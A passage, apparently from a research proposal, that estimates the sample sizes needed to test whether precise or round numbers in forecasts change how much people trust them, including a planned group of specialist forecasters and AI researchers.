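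The experiment would need about 4,700 participants, or about 785 for each combination of source and number type. This assumes that half the participants see 40 percent and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a precision effect that differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two sources. Most experiments on precise numbers have had fewer participants, though the kidney cancer study came closer, with 3,422.

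A separate group of specialists should include both experienced forecasters and AI researchers who rarely read forecasts, to show which kind of experience matters. Specialists are hard to recruit, and comparing round and precise figures among 200 of them could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even if no effect were detected, the digits might still have a smaller effect on specialists.
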